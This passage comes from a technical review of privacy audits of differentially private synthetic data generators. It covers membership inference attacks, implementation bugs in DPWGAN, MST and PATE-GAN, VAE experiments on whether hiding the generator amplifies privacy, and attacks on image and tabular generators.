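Elsewhere in the paper, Annamalai and colleagues give 3.02 instead of 2.88 for DPWGAN at a guarantee of 4. They do not explain the difference, but it does not change the conclusion. Their summary also lists different values for two other generators, 3.23 instead of 3.35 and 3.10 instead of 3.22, so the two sets of numbers may come from separate analyses.

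The lower bounds of zero for DPWGAN are also compatible with a little leakage through this attack. With 1,000 models per side, an attack with a true mu of 0.15, or an epsilon of about 0.5, would produce a lower bound of zero about half the time. The attack still clearly fell far short of 3.2.

The other methods show that access to synthetic records alone can sometimes be enough. These are the estimates on worst-case data with a guarantee of 4:

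| Generator | Attacker sees only synthetic records | Attacker also sees the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes (Hazy) | 2.64 | 3.35 |
| PrivBayes (DS) | 4.35 | 4.62 |
| MST (NIST) | about 0 | 2.06 |
| MST (Smartnoise) | about 0 | 3.22 |

PrivBayes (DS), from the DataSynthesizer library, exceeded its guarantee because of a bug. PrivBayes (Hazy) stayed within its guarantee, but an attacker who saw only its synthetic records still achieved a measured epsilon of about two-thirds of the guaranteed value. The Hazy guarantee uses replace-one neighbours, so an epsilon of 4 is stricter there than the same epsilon for MST or DPWGAN. Hiding the model therefore does not reliably reduce measured leakage to near zero, even when the same auditors use the same style of attack.

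### Does hiding the generator explain the gap?

Much of the drop from 2.88 to about 0 occurs even when DPWGAN's generator isn't hidden. The attacker in the discriminator test had the complete trained GAN and still did poorly. If hiding the generator had caused the drop, that attacker should have recovered most of the leakage.

That attacker still used only part of the model. The discriminator attack uses a single score from the discriminator and ignores the generator's parameters, and the canary attack also targets only the discriminator. Annamalai and colleagues write that they did not know how to attack the generator effectively with access to its parameters. Their audit therefore gives no good estimate of how much the generator leaks, which is what amplification by synthetic data release would reduce.

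The discriminator's leakage is a poor estimate of the generator's. The generator learns only from the discriminator's feedback, so some private information may never reach it. For example, a canary in one discriminator parameter might be easy to detect there but have almost no effect on the generator. Publishing the generator would then leak little, so hiding it would add little protection.

The attackers also searched for different things. The canary always pushes a single parameter in a known direction with the largest gradient that clipping allows. A real record's gradient changes during training, may be shorter than the clipping threshold and affects many parameters. Moving from the canary attack to the query-based attack removes the planted gradient and the attacker's direct access to the training steps, discriminator and generator. It also replaces an almost optimal test with a trained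 classifier, so the results cannot show how much each change contributed.

The audit did not test an attacker who plants gradients and then sees only the final parameters or only the synthetic records. Either test would have kept the canary the same and changed only what the attacker saw. Cebere and colleagues ran the first kind of test, with only the final parameters visible, on classifiers.

Ponomareva and colleagues write that a low bound gives more confidence in a mechanism when it stays low despite the auditor's best efforts. By that standard, the near-zero result for DPWGAN is weak evidence of amplification, and later work on MST gives a specific reason to doubt such results.

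### A near-zero result that later disappeared

*Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych, 2026) re-examined MST, one of the methods that had produced zeros in earlier audits, and also audited AIM, a related method that chooses which combinations of columns to count as it runs. With an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.01, the guarantee corresponded to a mu of 0.45, and an attacker who saw only synthetic records measured 0.43.

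The auditors used a dataset of ten identical records, (0,0,0), and added the target (1,1,1) to create its neighbour. They trained 5,000 models on each dataset and released 50 synthetic records per model. As in the query-based attack, the features were counts of the possible combinations of values, but a different classifier used them to estimate which dataset the model had been trained on.

The choice of threshold made a large difference. The 2024 audit used the threshold that gave the largest estimated leakage on a validation set. Ganev and colleagues found that such a rule can produce a threshold so low that the attacker raises far too many false alarms on new models, and the lower bound falls to zero. They instead used the threshold with the largest gap between the true and false positive rates, which was more stable. They believe this problem with the earlier rule explains the earlier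 zeros for MST under strong privacy guarantees.

The new experiment was easier in some respects. The auditors fixed in advance which combinations of columns the generator would count, whereas the full versions of MST and AIM choose them from the data. They also turned off a step that merges rare values, and they used a Bayesian interval that may not have the stated coverage over repeated audits. They ran the experiment with *dpmm*, a library by Mahiou, Dizche and colleagues (2025) that Ganev also helped to write. The result does not prove that the full versions leak this much through their synthetic data.

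The 2026 audit shows that a black-box estimate can rise from zero to nearly the full guarantee when auditors change the experiment and the attack. The 2024 audit used the same threshold rule for DPWGAN, so a similar failure may have contributed to its estimate of zero. The 2026 audit did not include a GAN, so this remains untested. An improved attack might gain less on a GAN than on MST. MST's synthetic records are designed to reproduce its noisy counts, which makes those counts easy to recover, whereas a GAN's output depends on its parameters in a much more complicated way.

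### Bugs that raised leakage above the guarantee

The 2024 audit also found generators that leaked more than their guarantees allowed. On ordinary data, the query-based attack detected violations in all 16 tests of the four implementations that were not competition entries. The distance attack detected violations in only seven of those tests. In the other nine, its AUC was near 0.5, while the query-based attack's was at least 0.95.

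These violations came from metadata, such as the list of categories in each column, which the software read from the private table without adding noise. If the target was the only person from a particular country, that country could appear in the synthetic data only when the target was in the training set. The auditors prevented this in the worst-case tests by giving both datasets the same possible values, so that they would measure the noise itself.

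The synthcity version of DPWGAN also reused a fixed random seed by default, so training on the same dataset always gave the same result. An attacker who knew both candidate datasets could run the software on each and compare the outputs. The noise offered no protection because the attacker could reproduce it exactly.

The audit found a new flaw in DPWGAN (NIST), which experts had checked during the competition. When the claimed epsilon was below 0.7, its privacy accountant used the exact number of training records to decide when to stop training, so adding one person could change the number of training steps. With a batch size of 1, the query-based attack gave epsilon estimates of 35.8 and 34.9 for claimed values of 0.1 and 0.4.

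These values depend on the Gaussian formula, which has no clear justification when the leak comes from the stopping time. The formula gives about these values for an attacker who makes almost no mistakes on 1,000 models per side. The general formula could certify at most 5.6 for such an attacker, still 56 times the claimed 0.1.

The attacks with access to the discriminator did not detect a large violation, because the bug mainly affected the generator. But those attackers also had the synthetic records and could have run the query-based attack on them, so their lower estimates must come from their choice of attack. This is direct evidence that the audit's white-box estimates for DPWGAN can miss leakage.

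Tighter attacks can reveal subtler errors. An older version of PrivBayes (DS) added too little Laplace noise, which made its true epsilon about twice the claimed value. The audit measured an epsilon of 2.03 when the claimed value was 1 and 3.92 when it was 2, close to the true values. The developers later corrected the noise.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the remaining violations in February 2024. By May, the responses were limited:

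| Generator | Problem | Status in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes (Hazy) | Metadata | Warning added |
| PrivBayes (DS) | Metadata and other pre-processing | No update |
| MST (Smartnoise) | Metadata | No update |
| DPWGAN (synthcity) | Metadata and reused seed | Both still present |
| DPWGAN (NIST) | Stopping time | No update |

In July 2026, synthcity's documentation for its private GAN still listed a default seed of 0, which suggests that the seed problem remains unless the user changes the setting. For PrivBayes and MST, users can instead choose the new implementations by Mahiou and colleagues, who designed their library to address known vulnerabilities, but the library does not include a GAN.

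### PATE-GAN

*The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) audits PATE-GAN, another widely used private GAN, which does not use DP-SGD. PATE-GAN divides the private data into separate parts and trains one discriminator, called a teacher, on each part. The teachers vote on whether a generated record looks real, and PATE-GAN adds Laplace noise to the vote. A student discriminator learns from these noisy votes, and the generator learns from the student. One person's record can directly influence only one teacher, which limits its effect on the vote.

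The auditors tested six public implementations, three of them released by the original method's developers. Each had a claimed epsilon of 1, but attacks using only synthetic records gave estimates well above 1 for all six, both on a tiny worst-case dataset and on a medical dataset of 858 patients. For the medical data, the attacker used only simple statistics for each column, such as the mean and standard deviation. With 400 outputs in the final test, even a perfect attack could not have certified an epsilon above about 4.7, so the true leakage may be much higher.

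Ganev and colleagues traced the failures to 19 privacy violations in the code. Two implementations had no teachers and trained a single discriminator on all the data. In another, an indexing error gave every teacher the same part of the data. sok-ppds' *Issues with Existing Repositories*, a separate list of faults in published code, describes the same error and reports that the program stops only after exceeding its privacy budget.

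That implementation also used a noise parameter where it needed the inverse. At the audited setting of 0.001, it added noise with a scale of 0.001 instead of 1,000, so the noise was far too small to hide one vote.

Two implementations divided the data correctly, and their main accounting error made training look less private than it was. They still leaked more than an epsilon of 1 allows. Ganev and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the method's published privacy analysis, which differs from the earlier analysis it was based on. They reported the problems in June 2024, and by February 2025 the developers had fixed none of them.

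The PATE-GAN audit shows that attacks on a GAN's synthetic records can work when leakage is large, as does the query-based attack that worked against DPWGAN's stopping-time bug. The near-zero estimate for DPWGAN therefore makes a gross failure on the tested datasets unlikely, but it cannot establish that the synthetic records leak less than a correctly trained generator would. The PATE-GAN audit cannot show whether hiding a correctly trained generator amplifies privacy either, because PATE-GAN's starting guarantees were false.

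## The direct test on variational autoencoders

The audits of DPWGAN changed both the attack and the attacker's access, so they could not isolate the effect of hiding the generator. Pierquin and colleagues (2026) used the same attack throughout, on synthetic records alone. They varied the number of records released and the dimension of the seed, two quantities from their theory. Their generators were VAEs trained with DP-SGD, so this is the closest test so far of whether the pattern predicted for linear generators also appears in neural networks.

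### Thousands of generators for two tiny datasets

D contains one copy of (1,1,1) and three of (0,0,0), and D′ contains two of each. The design follows the small worst-case datasets of Annamalai and colleagues. Both kinds of record occur in both datasets, so the appearance of either kind in the synthetic data doesn't reveal which dataset was used, and the attacker has to judge their proportions.

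Each VAE had two layers, a hidden layer of 64 units and a seed of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 numbers. Training ran for 50 epochs with all four records in every batch, a clipping threshold of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1. It used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.002. The auditors used 3,000 trained models to train the attacker's classifier, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for the final test. They released between 10 and 1,000 synthetic records per model. One round of experiments took about 18 hours on a single Nvidia A100 GPU.

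### Why the attack is close to optimal

Three binary columns allow only eight different records. A trained generator draws records independently, so their order carries no information, and a file of any length can be reduced to eight counts.

With three columns, the query-based attack can count matches to the target on seven sets of columns. These counts, together with the length of the file, determine how many times each of the eight possible records appears. For example, if 40 records have a 1 in the first two columns and 30 have a 1 in all three, then 10 records are (1,1,0). An attack that uses all seven sets therefore discards no information. Its only weakness is that the classifier has to learn how the counts differ between the two datasets from a few thousand examples.

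The classifier also uses the same few counts at every seed dimension. In an audit of images or wide tables, AUC might fall for larger models because their more complicated output is harder to classify. That explanation is much less plausible here, which is an advantage over the near-zero result for DPWGAN.

But a small domain also makes hiding the generator unusually effective. Eight probabilities that add up to 1 contain only seven free numbers, so even an unlimited file reveals just seven numbers about a decoder with hundreds or thousands of parameters. An image generator's output distribution is far more detailed and may reveal much more about its parameters.

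### More records and larger seeds

Pierquin and colleagues found that AUC rose with the number of records and then levelled off, at a lower value for VAEs with larger seeds. Both trends match the linear theory, in which even unlimited records reveal only the Gram matrix and amplification grows with the seed dimension.

A simplified example shows why the curve flattens. Suppose that (1,1,1) makes up 25 percent of the output on average when the generator is trained on D and 35 percent when it is trained on D′, and that this share varies between trained generators with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An attacker who estimates the share from 10 records has an AUC of about 0.66, which rises to 0.74 with 100 records and 0.76 with 1,000. Further records hardly help because the attacker already knows this generator's share almost exactly, but a share of, say, 30 percent could come from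 training on either D or D′.

The AUC of the best possible attack had to level off as the number of records grew, whether or not hiding the generator helps. Such an attack never gets worse with more records, since the attacker can ignore the extra ones, and its AUC cannot exceed 1. The height of the limit is more informative. It fell as the seed grew, so it must have been below 1 for at least the larger seeds. For those VAEs, an attacker with even a very large file could not be certain which dataset the curator had used.

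The test set is too small to reliably distinguish plateaus that are close together. If the 1,000 test models were split evenly between the two datasets, an AUC near 0.75 would have a margin of error of about ±0.03, so a difference of less than about 0.04 between two seed dimensions could be due to chance. A consistent decline across six dimensions would be stronger evidence than the difference between any single pair.

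### A guarantee that permits almost any result

The accounting for these VAEs gives a mu of about 14, or an epsilon of about 159 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. Under add-or-remove adjacency, mu is about 7 and epsilon about 54, which still allows an AUC of about 0.9999997.

An AUC of 0.6 and an AUC of 0.95 would both be far below what this guarantee permits, so the gap alone is almost no evidence for or against amplification. The audit could not have confirmed the guarantee either, because with 500 test models per dataset, a perfect attack would demonstrate a mu of at most 4.9 with 95 percent confidence, even with the Gaussian formula. The actual privacy loss for this pair may also be well below 14, because that figure assumes that the two records' clipped gradients point in exactly opposite directions at every step.

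At such a high privacy loss, the theorem would not guarantee any amplification. In a linear generator with a mu of 14, the parameter matrices for the two datasets would be 14 noise units apart, so at least one would have a length of 7 or more. Even with 128 seed entries, the proven bound for a Rényi order of 2 stops improving on post-processing at about half that length. The formula for small differences does predict that the plateau falls as seed entries are added. At a length of 7, the leakage from unlimited records would drop from 97 percent of the model's leakage with 4 seed entries to 44 percent with 128. But that formula is exact only when the two datasets produce nearly identical parameters.

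The theorem requires bounded parameters, but Pierquin and colleagues did not bound those of the VAEs. They claim only qualitative agreement, writing that the experiments "further support the relevance of our theory beyond the linear setting". The case for amplification therefore rests on the trend with seed dimension, which could have other causes.

### What else changes with the seed

The experiment cannot show whether the synthetic records leaked less than the trained VAE, because the attacker never received the VAE. If larger VAEs leak less even when the attacker can inspect them, their synthetic records will usually leak less too, even if hiding the VAE adds no privacy. The published settings suggest several ways this could happen, but these are inferences from the design, not findings of Pierquin and colleagues.

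One possible explanation involves the penalty in the VAE's loss for seeds that depart from a standard Gaussian. Each seed entry contributes separately to this penalty, so 128 entries make 32 times as many contributions as 4. If the penalty takes up more of the gradient length that clipping allows, less is left for the reconstruction term, which most clearly separates (1,1,1) from (0,0,0). Replacing one record with the other would then change the training less. The weight of 0.1 on the penalty reduces this effect but does not remove it.

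The encoder is another possible cause. If both halves of the VAE have two layers with bias terms, the network grows from about 1,300 parameters with 4 seed entries to about 25,300 with 128, and the encoder's share rises from 60 to 67 percent. The curator discards the encoder, so any trace of a record there is unavailable both to someone who receives the generator and to someone who receives only synthetic records. A larger seed may therefore shift more of each record's influence into the encoder.

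DP-SGD adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 for each parameter, so the additional parameters raise the typical length of the whole noise vector from about 36 to about 159. The sum of the four clipped gradients never exceeds a length of 4. The extra noise does not weaken an attacker who sees every step, because such an attacker can ignore noise in every direction except the one in which the two datasets differ. However, the decoder may learn much less of the pattern in the data.

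Whether that would count as amplification depends on what an attacker could learn from the decoder's parameters. If they still identified the dataset while the records it generates became less and less revealing, hiding the decoder would protect privacy. The linear theory predicts something similar, since its largest gains occur in generators that have learned very little. But the noise also changes training and might make the parameters less informative, in which case the lower plateau would reflect a more private generator.

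Hidden starting weights, like hidden seeds and parameters, could partly explain a plateau below 1. Adam normally moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so in 50 steps a weight moves at most about 0.1. PyTorch's default initial weights for an output layer with 64 inputs lie between −0.125 and 0.125. If the VAEs used that default with a new random start for each model, much of the variation between finished generators would come from their starting weights. This randomness makes the attacker's task harder, but standard DP accounting does not count it because it assumes that the attacker knows the starting weights.

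### The two datasets differ in their average

The choice of datasets also raises doubt about whether the test matches the theorem. In D, a quarter of the values in each column are 1, and in D′ half of them are. A generator that learned either dataset would reproduce that dataset's column averages, which an attacker can estimate from the synthetic records.

The linear theorem does not cover this kind of leakage. Decoders normally contain constant terms, which unlimited records would expose, but the theorem's generator has none. The theorem's mechanism would therefore protect the difference between these two datasets only to the extent that training had stored it in other weights.

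The VAE is also far from linear, since its output takes only the values 0 and 1. Pierquin and colleagues propose a linear approximation for nonlinear generators, but it works best when the seeds have low variance, and in a standard VAE their variance is 1. The falling plateau may still be a form of amplification, but it could come from a different mechanism that would depend on different properties of the generator.

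### The missing comparison

The most useful addition would be an attack on the same VAEs with access to the model. The auditor could save the parameters during training and test the leakage at each seed dimension in four ways:

| What the attacker sees | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Every noisy training step | The privacy loss of the whole training run |
| The final decoder | The leakage that synthetic data release is supposed to reduce |
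| The decoder's eight output probabilities | The limit for unlimited synthetic records |
| A file of 10 to 1,000 records | The leakage that the experiment measured |

The auditor could estimate the privacy loss of the whole run without training an attack. At each step, the auditor would calculate the clipped gradient sum for both datasets at the current parameters and record the distance between them. The square root of the sum of the squared distances, divided by the noise multiplier, gives an approximate mu for that run. If this mu fell as the seed grew, changes in training would explain at least part of the lower plateau. If it stayed constant, the loss of information would have to occur between the training steps and the released records.

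The attack on the final decoder would help show whether the plateau falls because of amplification. If the decoder leaked equally at every seed dimension while the plateau fell, that would be direct evidence of amplification for this pair of datasets. If the decoder's leakage fell at the same rate as the plateau, the trend would provide no evidence that larger seeds increase amplification. Storing 5,000 decoders of the largest size would take only about 170 megabytes.

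This attack is harder to make optimal than the one on synthetic records. The classifier would have to find a small difference among thousands of parameters, and two decoders can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. Starting every model from the same known weights would make the task easier and would remove one source of randomness hidden from the attacker. In a separate test, the auditor could reveal the seeds along with the synthetic records to measure how much of the protection depends on keeping the seeds secret.

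The test would need more noise than the original experiment. With a mu of 14, an attacker with the model might reach an AUC of nearly 1 at every seed dimension, which would hide large differences in leakage. A noise multiplier of about 7 would reduce mu to 2 and limit AUC to 0.92. A generator would learn very little from four records under that much noise, so the datasets would need to be larger, although replacing one record would then change the data less. The auditor should also report how well the generators reproduce the proportions in D and D′, since a generator that learns nothing from its training data protects privacy but isn't useful.

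The linear theory also predicts that unlimited records leak more as the parameters grow relative to the noise. An experiment could test this by comparing several limits on the size of the parameters while keeping the seed dimension, and so the number of parameters, fixed. This would test the theory more specifically than changing the seed dimension, which alters the whole network.

### Related evidence

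No one seems to have published a replication of the VAE experiment, or a larger version that includes access to the model. The nearest independent evidence is in Ge and colleagues' *Quantifying observable privacy in differentially private generative models under black-box access*, where leakage fell as the effective seed dimension grew, in agreement with the VAE trend. Leakage also rose sublinearly over repeated releases. This is compatible with a plateau but does not establish one, because growth with the square root of the number of releases is also sublinear and has no limit.

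The distinction between the effective seed dimension and the number of seed entries may matter for VAEs. For example, a generator that produces only (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) needs a single random number to choose between them. Similarly, a well-trained decoder with a 128-entry seed could ignore nearly all of the seed, and adding entries would then increase the nominal dimension without making the output harder to interpret. Noisy training might instead give every entry some random influence.

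Annamalai and colleagues compared levels of access to DPWGAN but did not test whether the gap between them depended on seed dimension. Sebag and colleagues trained GANs and diffusion models with the same DP-SGD mechanism and privacy budget and attacked both with shadow models. They call their setting black-box, but their attacks use the models' losses or logits (raw output scores), which a file of synthetic records does not contain. They compared how much the two types of generator leak and did not measure the effect of hiding the generator.

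## Attacks on image and tabular generators trained on ordinary data

The VAE experiment used two tiny datasets designed to expose leakage. Most published attacks instead target generators trained on ordinary images or tables, where a typical record resembles many others. These attacks show what a realistic attacker might learn.

### GANs and diffusion models on handwritten digits

Sebag and colleagues compared private GANs and diffusion models on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They split the images in half. One half supplied the target model's training images (members) and some held-out images (non-members). They drew 20 random training sets from the other half and trained a shadow model on each. The attacker knows the architecture, training procedure and privacy parameters, and uses the shadow models to learn how the scores of members differ from those of non-members.

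For a GAN, the score is the discriminator's raw output, as in the LOGAN attack. For a diffusion model, the attacker adds noise to the image and measures the denoiser's error in predicting that noise. A small error suggests that the image was in the training data. The attacker then uses the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) to compare how likely the error would be for a member and for a non-member.

The private models had an epsilon of 10, 5 or 1 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. Sebag and colleagues trained two versions of the private GAN. The fixed-step version makes a set number of discriminator updates per generator update, and the adaptive version adjusts that number according to how well the discriminator recognises fakes. They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images and is lower for better images.

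| | No DP | ε = 10 | ε = 5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest AUC the guarantee allows | – | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| AUC, diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| AUC, fixed-step GAN | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| AUC, adaptive GAN | – | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| FID, diffusion model | 3.1 | 14.1 | 30.2 | 72.9 |
| FID, fixed-step GAN | 5.1 | 39.7 | 101.8 | 183.2 |
| FID, adaptive GAN | – | 18.6 | 34.1 | 73.2 |

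The limits in the first row assume that the guarantee has a Gaussian shape, which is usually a good approximation after many noisy steps. This assumption makes them lower than the general limit of e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

At an epsilon of 10, all three private models leaked far less than the guarantee allows. At an epsilon of 1, the guarantee itself allows little leakage for any attack to detect. The diffusion model's AUC of 0.52 is also weak evidence of leakage, because the adaptive GAN's AUC of 0.48 is equally far from 0.5 and probably reflects random error.

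The diffusion attack looks stronger at the single threshold for which Sebag and colleagues report error rates. At an epsilon of 1, it flagged 36 percent of members and 26 percent of non-members. A Gaussian guarantee allows a detection rate of only about 35 percent at that false positive rate, so the attack would have reached the theoretical limit on ordinary digits. That would be remarkable, and the result needs replication. The results table gives no margins of error, and the two rates fit poorly with the reported AUC of 0.52, since an ROC curve drawn in straight lines through that one point has an AUC of 0.55.

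### Image quality and the choice of attack

The fixed-step GAN produced much worse images than the diffusion model, so it may have leaked less because it learned less. The adaptive GAN makes this explanation less likely, because at an epsilon of 5 or 1 its images were almost as good as the diffusion model's, yet its AUC was still lower.

However, FID measures the generator's output, while the GAN attack examines the discriminator. A GAN could have a good generator and a discriminator that retains little about individual images, or the reverse. The attacks also differ in strength. The GAN attack uses a single discriminator output, while the diffusion attack uses prediction errors at several noise levels together with a likelihood ratio. This difference could therefore explain part of the gap between the models.

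The comparison is also uneven as evidence about released models, because the diffusion attack used the denoiser, which a curator would publish, while the GAN attack used the discriminator, which a curator would normally discard. Neither attack used generated images.

### The stability argument

Sebag and colleagues explain the difference through uniform stability. A training method is β-stable if removing one training record changes the loss on any record by at most β. When the loss barely changes, the attack score barely changes either, and a threshold on the score cannot separate members from non-members well. They prove that

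TPR − FPR ≤ 2 · Q · L_s · β,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. L_s measures how strongly the score responds to a change in the loss. Q is the highest density of the scores: if many scores lie close together, a small shift can move many of them across the threshold.

To bound β, they compare two DP-SGD runs that use the same batches and the same noise, but only one of which includes the record. With m training records and batches of b, the record enters a batch with probability b/m. Clipping means that it can then shift the average gradient by at most C/b. The expected shift is therefore at most C/m per step, and after T steps with learning rate α the parameters of the two runs differ by at most αTC/m on average. If the loss changes at most L times as much as the parameters, this gives

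β ≤ 2LCαT/m.

The same formula covers the GAN's discriminator. A diffusion model has a larger bound because its loss gives extra weight to images with little added noise. At noise level s, the weight is

λ(s) = (s² + s_data²)/(s · s_data)²,

where s_data is the standard deviation of the data. If s_data is 1, the weight is 2 at a noise level of 1, 101 at 0.1 and 10,001 at 0.01. With an average weight of λ̄ and a largest possible prediction error of B, the bound becomes

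β ≤ 4λ̄LBCαT/m.

Sebag and colleagues add that diffusion models typically train for more steps, and conclude that they are much less stable than GANs.

The argument compares two upper bounds, so it cannot establish that attackers gain a larger advantage against diffusion models than against GANs. If the advantage is at most 0.1 for one model and at most 0.9 for the other, the true values could still be 0.08 and 0.02. A proof would need a lower bound for diffusion models that exceeds the upper bound for GANs.

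The large weights may not matter for this attack. The attacker's score is the prediction error without the weights, and clipping at C limits an image's effect on the parameters however large the weights are. Under the same assumptions, the score can therefore change by at most 2LB times the distance between the parameters, or 2LBCαT/m. This bound does not depend on the average weight λ̄, the main reason given for the extra leakage.

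The derivation also assumes that the two runs take identical steps whenever a batch omits the record, which is true only until the runs first differ. After that, the other records' gradients also differ between the runs, and with a non-convex loss the difference can grow.

The bound also does not explain the measurements. It does not include the noise level, because both runs receive the same noise, but the two models had almost the same AUC without DP (0.75 and 0.74) and diverged once training was private. The claim that private diffusion models leak more therefore rests more on the experiment than on the theory, and the experiment covers only one simple dataset.

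### How an average can hide the records at risk

Suppose a generator completely exposes 1 percent of its training records and reveals nothing about the others. An attack scored on all records has an AUC of 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. But at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it detects 1.1 percent of members, eleven times as many as random guessing. If members and non-members are equally common, about 92 percent of the records it flags were in the training data.

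In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022), Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso attacked synthetic tables one target record at a time. They trained shadow generators with and without each target and found that protection varied from record to record, with some outliers still exposed. Hafner and Sun explain in *Empirical Privacy Evaluations of Generative and Predictive Machine Learning Models* (2024) that an attack that applies one decision rule to many records measures their average risk. To measure the risk to one person, the auditor has to keep that person's record as the target across all the shadow models.

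The MNIST attacks measure average risk. The attacker trained the shadow models on a separate half of the images, and so could not learn how the target model would respond to any particular image. An unusual image could be much more exposed than average, even with an AUC near 0.5.

In *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) tested how much synthetic images made without DP leak about outliers. They mislabelled 500 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, to imitate the most vulnerable records. They then trained classifiers on the synthetic images and tested whether an attacker could detect the mislabelled originals. For several methods, tests on average records severely understated the leakage of the mislabelled ones.

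Even among vulnerable records, an average detection rate can hide large differences. One method starts with copies of some private images and adjusts them until they represent the whole dataset. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the attack detected 18 percent of the mislabelled images overall. It detected 89 percent of those the method had started from and 0.16 percent of the rest, close to the 0.1 percent expected from guessing.

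Another method had a detection rate of only 1.5 percent, although its synthetic images looked almost identical to the private ones. The attack examined the classifier's outputs, so it missed a leak that was visible in the images. A low score can therefore result from the attacker's choice of evidence as well as the choice of records.

### Private tabular generators

Two recent studies attacked the output of tabular generators trained with DP-SGD and kept the target fixed. Both found success rates close to guessing, but one study is more informative than the other.

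Sidorenko and Tiwald (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN*, tested a neural network that generates a row one column at a time. Both work for MOSTLY AI, which develops the network. They used 1,000 records from a US census table and chose two unusual targets by measuring each record's distance from its five nearest neighbours. They then trained 1,000 shadow generators, half with the target and half with another record in its place. The attacker knows the training data and the generator's design but sees only synthetic records.

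Without DP, the strongest attack, which used correlations between pairs of columns, had an AUC of 0.635. With an epsilon of 1, all the attacks had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.52. Because the strongest attack worked without DP, the drop is evidence that DP-SGD protected these two people against the methods tested.

This result is not evidence that hiding the generator helped. The experiment replaces the target with another record, which doubles mu if the stated epsilon refers to adding or removing one record. At a delta of 10⁻⁵, the guarantee would then allow an AUC of about 0.65, so even the unprotected generator's result would be within that limit. Sidorenko and Tiwald also tested a version without DP that replaced rare categories and clipped extreme values. Its AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.55, so these attacks could barely distinguish a generator with a strong formal guarantee from one with none.

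Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*, built private versions of two generators, the GAN-based CTGAN and the variational autoencoder TVAE. They removed several leaks not covered by the formal accounting of earlier private versions. For example, ordinary CTGAN fits its numerical categories to the private data, so they used fixed categories based on ranges assumed to be public.

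Both generators were trained on six datasets, mostly financial, with an epsilon of 1, 5 or 10. The canary was a training record with the wrong label, and the attacker had to decide whether a file of 1,000 synthetic records came from a generator whose training data included the canary. The attack failed, with accuracy between 47 and 53 percent, but it also failed against generators trained without DP, with accuracy between 41 and 55 percent. In most cases, the attacker's classifier gave the same answer for every file.

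The design probably gave the attack too little information. For each condition, Zuo and colleagues trained ten pairs of shadow generators but only one pair of test generators, which produced all 100 test files. Random differences between those two training runs could easily hide the canary's effect. This would also explain why the success rates varied more than expected for independent test files. By comparison, the DPWGAN audit trained 10,000 generators per experiment.

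Some of the private generators had also learned very little. In the census data, 24 percent of people belonged to the higher income group, but TVAE with an epsilon of 10 almost never generated anyone from it, and a classifier trained on the generated records did no better than guessing. Such a generator may protect privacy, but its records have little use. Zuo and colleagues conclude that low attack success does not show that synthetic data protects the people in the training set.

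A different attack might have done better. In a benchmark of nine tabular generators and 57 datasets, *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) found that no attack was consistently best.

### Medical images

Images released from a private generator can leak detectable information about its training data, as happened with chest X-rays. In *SoK*, a survey with its own benchmark, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used DP-SGD to fine-tune parts of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, on 2,000 X-rays. Their attacker has examples of X-rays that were and weren't in the training data, and compares each X-ray with all the synthetic ones. If an X-ray is unusually similar to its closest synthetic matches, the attacker guesses that it was in the training data.

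| Epsilon | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the attack on released X-rays | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

AUC generally rose with epsilon, which suggests that the attack detected real leakage. Ordinary patients' images can therefore leave traces in synthetic data from a DP-trained model, at least when the guarantee is loose. At an epsilon of 10, the attack's AUC was still far below the maximum of about 0.92 that the guarantee allows at a delta of 10⁻⁵.

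Another result from the same benchmark suggests that this attack, which had an AUC of 0.58, missed much of the leakage. Chung and colleagues trained a disease classifier on the synthetic X-rays and attacked it using its loss on real ones. For the generator with an epsilon of 10, this attack had an AUC of 0.97. A classifier trained only on the released images cannot reveal more about the private data than the images do, because training it is post-processing. If the 0.97 is correct, the best attack on the images must therefore be at least as successful.

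The higher number needs checking, however, because even with a delta of 1 in 1,000, a Gaussian guarantee with an epsilon of 10 would limit AUC to about 0.96. The experiment may contain an error or a leak that the accounting did not cover. Many of the published AUCs for the face and skin-lesion datasets are also identical to three decimal places, which is some reason for caution. The X-ray results on released images do not have this problem, but they need replication too.

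### Low attack success and amplification

Zhao and Zhang also trained one image classifier directly on private data, with so little DP-SGD noise that its epsilon of about 44 million gave no meaningful privacy guarantee. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the attacker detected only 0.4 percent of the mislabelled images, compared with all of them when the classifier had no protection. Hiding a generator cannot explain this gap, because the experiment did not use one. A similar gap for synthetic data could therefore occur without any amplification from releasing only synthetic data.

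An attack that works without DP and fails with it provides useful evidence. This happened in both the digit and census experiments, which suggests that DP-SGD greatly reduced the risk from the attacks tested, at least for typical digit images and for two unusual people in the census data. A curator could reasonably consider such results when judging the practical risk of a release, but the results reflect the combined effect of the training noise, the data and the attacker's limited knowledge.

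None of these studies attacked the same model through both its parameters and the records it generated, so none isolates the effect of hiding the generator. Such a test would work poorly at an epsilon of 1, where even an attacker who saw every training step could reach an AUC of only about 0.58, and a modest experiment could not reliably detect a further drop. A drop would be easier to detect at an epsilon of 10, provided that the attack on the parameters succeeded.

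## Tests of language models and the synthetic text they produce

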